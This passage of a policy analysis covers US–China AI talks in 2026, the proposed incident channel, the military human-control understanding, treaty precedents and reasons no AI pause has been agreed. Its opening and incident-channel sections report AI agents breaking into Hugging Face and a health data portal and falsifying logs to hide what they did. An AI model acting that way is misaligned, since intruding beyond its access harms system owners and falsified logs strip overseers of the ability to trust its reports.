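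Several incidents that summer gave the two governments more to discuss. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. People also used AI systems for deliberate attacks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a hacking incident linked to China.

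These incidents seem to have played only a limited part in prompting the diplomacy. Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold a dialogue. Their governments' joint plans refer to "incidents" without naming any, and journalists and outside experts have supplied most of the examples. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has talked publicly about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but as a reason for American companies to stay ahead.

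The incidents do show why two rivals might want a fast way to reach each other. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

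### The dialogue and the incident channel

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, policy specialists MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the two governments to keep their dialogue narrow and exchange technical good practice about cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems. They would leave out export controls, open-source models and Chinese access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because the Geneva meeting had stalled without that mix. A narrow dialogue is more likely to survive a trade dispute, but it could not lead directly to a limit on training, because that would require the two countries to discuss chips.

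The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. Both are senior enough to get a decision from their presidents, but they also negotiate over tariffs, so a tariff dispute could now hold up work on AI safety.

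The presidents' own summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night, the White House published its account of the dialogue and the incident channel, and China published its own the next day. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", according to the text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, while China promised one "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China still called it AI in its statement. Small differences like these would matter a great deal in a treaty, where both sides need to have agreed to the same words, but they don't matter much in a plan to hold talks.

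Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts have suggested some answers:

- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.
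- Paul Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. The channel would probably need its own technical staff.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the channel would let the US government tell China within hours that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered an attack could say the same, so China would want evidence, such as the agents' logs. Those logs might reveal secrets about the model, and the agents might have falsified them, as agents reportedly did in the Hugging Face case. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

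The two countries' armed forces have a better-developed arrangement for accidents at sea and in the air. They have written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and their officers meet to review how each side has followed them. The latest review took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue has no rules to review yet. If it develops, a reasonable first step might be to agree on a list of things that AI agents must not do to the other country's networks.

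### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

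No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, VOA reports, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's description. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account includes no specific limits on military systems. Trump and Xi also met Russia's leader in Shenzhen. The three leaders' joint statement covered UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

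Bessent's words also allow at least two rules, one covering "any" military decision and the other only "major" actions. Neither rule makes clear what a human has to do. If an officer approves an operation and an AI system then chooses 500 targets without further review, a human has decided to launch the operation but not whom to attack. Centrum.cz raises the same question, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with a written rule, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person chose its target.

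The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but less definite. Both deal with how armed forces use AI and place no limit on the capabilities of the AI that companies may build. Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that "we have to be careful".

### Did the November dialogue take place?

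The governments had promised another exchange in November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) expected to happen in Shenzhen. But the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, also treated the session as still to come. In it, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

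It seems that by early December no one had publicly reported that the 27 November session took place, or published a result from it. The officials may have met quietly, postponed the session or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Neither government had announced that the incident channel was working, so it is best treated as a plan until one of them does.

Trump and Xi will have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and that they would meet, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw the summit as a setting for that meeting.

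AI is on the G20 agenda, but mainly as a source of growth. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists three main subjects: deregulation, plentiful energy, and innovation in AI and other new technologies. An agreement to slow AI down would fit badly with deregulation and innovation. The presidents could still settle some details of the incident channel when they meet, though neither government has promised to.

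Relations before Miami were mixed. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said Washington wanted "strategic stability" with China, not its "strangulation". On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry complained about a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. It objected to American export controls, including the November rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries.

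Gulf News also says the new controls have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. If so, these controls, which the United States imposed on China without its agreement, slowed AI development more than any other official measure that autumn. The controls also give Chinese companies more reason to use chips made in China, which foreign suppliers could not later withhold to enforce a treaty. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is already training its next main model on its own chips.

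### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's state visit ended, Trump signed the accord on "super intelligence" with OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies. The companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator, to have internal controls, and to make a board committee responsible for those controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but no court can enforce it.

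The accord is between one government and companies in its own country, and it gives foreign governments no right to see an auditor's findings. It also sets no limit on the size of training runs, so a company with the required committee and auditor could double its largest run every few months and still keep every promise. The accord could become useful to diplomats if auditors published enough for outsiders to judge whether the companies were complying.

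### The official record beside the proposals

The table compares these acts with the four types of proposal. The last row covers the military understandings, which don't fit any of the four types.

| Proposal | Closest official acts | Do they bind? | Does anyone check? | Do they limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | No, neither has inspectors | No |
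| Treaty on transparency and audits | US–Chinese incident channel; White House accord; Council of Europe convention; EU AI Act | Only the convention, for countries that ratify it, and the EU Act | The EU enforces its Act; companies choose their auditors under the accord | No fixed cap, though the EU can remove a model from its market |
| Joint safety research | *International AI Safety Report*; network of safety institutes; planned US–Chinese exchange on testing | No | No | No |
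| Agreed pause | Companies' promises at the Seoul summit | No | Each company judges itself | Only if a company decides that its own threshold requires it |
| None of the four | Lima and Shenzhen understandings on military AI | No | No | No, they concern use |

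## Why has none of the full proposals been adopted?

OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority in May 2023. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to limit how capable its AI could become. People explain this in at least five ways: international institutions are too slow, governments don't believe in the danger, each leading power hopes to win or fears losing, nobody can check compliance well enough, or companies and domestic politics get in the way. Each is partly true. A good explanation also has to account for the timing. The two governments agreed on very little from 2023 to 2025, but over about six months in 2026 they revived their talks, planned an incident channel and promised each other "guardrails".

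### Are international institutions just slow?

Treaties on dangerous technologies have usually taken years. The table counts from the first formal proposal by a government.

| Treaty | First proposal | In force | What came before agreement | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, by Ireland | 1970 (12 years) | The Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test; a bargain that offered help with nuclear energy | IAEA inspectors |
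| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968, by Britain | 1975 (7 years) | The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969; negotiators set chemical weapons aside | No inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969, by the Soviet Union and its allies | 1997 (28 years) | Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s; the end of the Cold War | Inspectors from a dedicated organisation |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983, by Norway, Finland and Sweden | 1989 (6 years) | The discovery of the ozone hole; the prospect of substitute chemicals | Governments report their own data, and scientists can measure the air |

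None of these treaties was in force four years after it was first proposed, so it is not surprising that no AI treaty is in force yet. It is harder to explain why nobody is negotiating one. Within three years of Ireland's proposal, the UN General Assembly had unanimously asked for a treaty, and diplomats finished the text of the Biological Weapons Convention in little more than three years.

The UN's divisions can't be the main obstacle, because great powers can work around them. The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's text between themselves, then presented identical drafts to the other negotiators. The United States and China could do the same with a limit on AI.

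The Trump administration says it does not want any global institution. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He said each country's representatives should regulate on its behalf. Trump repeated on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

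The next day, he announced that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to a world regulator but not to a deal between two powers. That position would rule out most versions of an IAEA for AI but leave some room for an arrangement like the US–Chinese council in MIRI's draft. But on 19 November he also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and a pause would certainly do that.

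### Countries outside the two powers

Many other governments want more international regulation of AI than the United States does. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI just before the General Assembly's September debate. Neither the United States nor China signed. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the General Assembly for regulation, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Guterres also said that the countries leading in AI must share information about new dangers.

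Small countries have started treaties before. Ireland first proposed the NPT, and the Nordic countries first proposed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but in both cases the larger powers had their own reasons to agree. Supporters of AI limits outside the United States and China have some leverage, since companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are essential to the chip industry. Using it against the United States would be risky for governments that depend on American protection.

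Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology often also adopt a Cold War picture and overlook countries other than the main rivals. Some of those countries worry mainly about safety, while others worry more about missing out on AI, which is why the Delhi declaration was mostly about sharing the benefits. An agreement that only restricted AI would give this second group little reason to join.

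### Do governments believe in the danger?

Trump has mostly dismissed warnings about advanced AI. In September 2026 he called them "a hoax" and promised that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A 'Sick Conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By 20 November he sounded less sure, saying that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super".

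His administration has taken misuse more seriously than he has taken loss of control. Kratsios told the Security Council that the administration had worked with frontier companies on testing new models. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

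China's official language has changed more clearly. Four people at the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In July 2026 Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global framework based on consensus. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both remarks. MIRI wants a halt and collected the most encouraging statements it could find, but Xi's remarks still differ substantially from what Chinese officials reportedly said in Geneva.

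Chinese technical guidance now names some of the same dangers that worry American researchers, including AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes a test environment. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that this guidance gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access during training. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so a laboratory that kept its most capable model for internal use might avoid them.

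In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing down AI development.

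Disbelief in the danger explains a lot about Trump's position and about China's in 2024, but less about the first year after Bletchley. The Biden administration took the possibility of runaway AI seriously enough to raise it in Geneva, and the United States and China had both signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm, but neither proposed a limit. A government can believe in the danger and still think that falling behind is worse.

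### Winning and losing

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win. Trump had said in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." From the other side, Xiao (2026) complains in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many American policy discussions.

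Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap", according to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the last three American administrations differed in emphasis but all treated China as their main strategic competitor in AI. Chinese leaders may therefore doubt that a new president would change much.

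Agreement is especially hard when both sides think they can win. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot", while Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Suppose a mutual halt is worth 10 to each country, winning a race is worth 18 and losing is worth 0. At even odds, racing is worth 9 on average, so both countries should halt. But if each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, racing looks worth 10.8 to both, even though their chances can't add up to 120%.

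Some experts doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Scott Kennedy, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks the United States is focused on reaching AGI, while China wants to spread AI through manufacturing and the rest of its economy. If he is right, China would give up relatively little by accepting a ban on building superintelligence. China could also argue that the Americans created the problem and should be the ones to stop.

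Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China has chosen to stay behind. He points out that heads of Chinese laboratories complain about lacking compute, and that some have said they may never catch up. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which also suggests an interest in the frontier. Chinese companies may be behind because they lack chips and money, in which case Beijing would have more to give up than Kennedy's account implies.

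### Would limits lock in the leader?

Whether an agreement would freeze the American lead over China depends on what it limits. If both countries stopped adding chips, the United States would keep its advantage of about seven to one in AI compute, so China has the most reason to call this kind of agreement a trap.

A low cap on training runs would take away most of the benefit the United States gets from its extra chips when training new models. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than DeepSeek has already used to train a model, so Chinese companies could easily reach it. The United States would still have the better existing models and could run more copies of them. If the cap later rose while export controls stayed in place, American companies could use each increase first.

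China would probably ask for better access to chips in return for accepting a limit, which American negotiators have reasons to resist. Remler warns against repeating earlier deals, and the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and gets concessions that Washington later regrets, as with China's entry to the World Trade Organization. According to Fudan University, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

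The NPT shows that countries will sometimes accept an unequal treaty if they get something in return. Most countries without nuclear weapons joined because they wanted nuclear energy and did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. One of the two countries essential to an AI treaty could refuse for the same reason.

### Would better verification have made the difference?

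The treaties on biological and chemical weapons suggest that the need for verification can delay a treaty for a long time. Diplomats at first discussed the two kinds of weapons together, then separated biological weapons and quickly finished a treaty on them without inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections, took four times as long, and for many years the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors visit sites on demand. The comparison is rough, though, because armies also considered chemical weapons more useful and were more reluctant to give them up.

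Governments accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspectors partly because they did not expect to lose much. American officials thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. A pause in AI would require both governments to stop work that they think could decide which of them is the stronger power, so neither is likely to accept it without verification.

Even so, poor verification doesn't explain why governments haven't begun with measures that are easier to check, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centres and letting inspectors count the chips. If verification had been the main obstacle, they would probably also have spent far more on it than the few million dollars known to have gone into the equipment. Trump and Kratsios have based their public objections on growth, sovereignty and competition with China, and those objections would remain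 even if chips could be monitored perfectly.

### Companies, Congress and voters

Industry has both delayed and helped past treaties. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, resisted controls for years. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the Montreal Protocol followed a year later. AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell during a pause.

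Nevertheless, in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, The Straits Times reports. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, thought the risks were overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks said that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. A single company can do that, but it may lose its place to a competitor, which is why the company heads asked for coordination.

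The companies are therefore hard to blame for the American government's refusal that September, but investors would have had a lot to lose from a real halt. Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of an industry that Gulf News calls a major driver of the US economy.

In Congress, the clearest call for a pause is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose.

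Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could apply to AGI as well as superintelligence. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

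The November midterm elections improved those odds somewhat. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari said afterwards that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this couldn't wait until 2027. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Support for oversight is also broader than support for a pause. The ten House members from both parties who wrote to their leaders in September asked for faster action on existing AI bills.

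American voters appear to favour caution. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The question did not mention a pause or a treaty, and people who support safety rules may not want to stop training. Midterm voters from both parties also opposed unrestricted growth in data centres, according to KJZZ, but local complaints were about noise and the environment, so this opposition is little evidence of how voters view superintelligence.

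Public opinion in China is harder to judge. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet debate there to "control, not consent". Scientists can still argue for caution in state media. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority. China Daily published the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. China's government can overrule its companies more easily than the American government can, so domestic opposition is a weaker explanation for China's failure to propose a limit.

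### What changed in 2026?

Rivalry, weak verification and divided institutions help to explain the inaction of 2023 to 2025. None of these problems eased much in 2026, and the United States even tightened its chip controls in November, so they can't explain why the two governments started talking again.

Alarm is a better explanation. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that discussions about an emergency channel had been prompted by concern in both capitals about Anthropic's Mythos model, which people in industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Sullivan said the Trump administration had shown little interest in resuming the dialogue, but that this changed within a few weeks. The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents came later, so they may have kept the talks going but did not start them. Growing technical outages in the United States then led Trump to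 replace the White House's cyber director before he announced the guardrails.

A less flattering explanation is that Trump and Xi had several meetings planned for 2026 and needed something to announce at each one. An AI dialogue is easy to agree to and sounds important. According to KJZZ, Trump's November trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking, on other subjects as well as AI, which fits this explanation. Alarm and summit diplomacy could both have played a part, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

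Rivalry still seems the best explanation for why the talks have gone no further. A limit on training would affect each country's position in the race, whereas a channel for reporting accidents does not. Judging by the earlier treaties, a shock may also take years to have its full effect. Six years passed between the Cuban missile crisis and the signing of the NPT, and the AI incidents of 2026 were much less frightening than the threat of nuclear war.

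Liu Chong has suggested managing AI risk separately from the rivalry between China and the United States. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In a September 2026 article, he proposed that the two countries first develop a common language for AI risks, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. They would agree on which kinds of autonomous behaviour are dangerous, what counts as a security incident, and when rising risk should make developers slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy.

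Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for fixed red lines, so he would adjust the response as the risk changes. That is more flexible than a compute cap, but it would give inspectors less to measure. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. If the two countries agreed on a point at which training must stop, an American company would probably reach it first, so officials in Washington could suspect a trap too.
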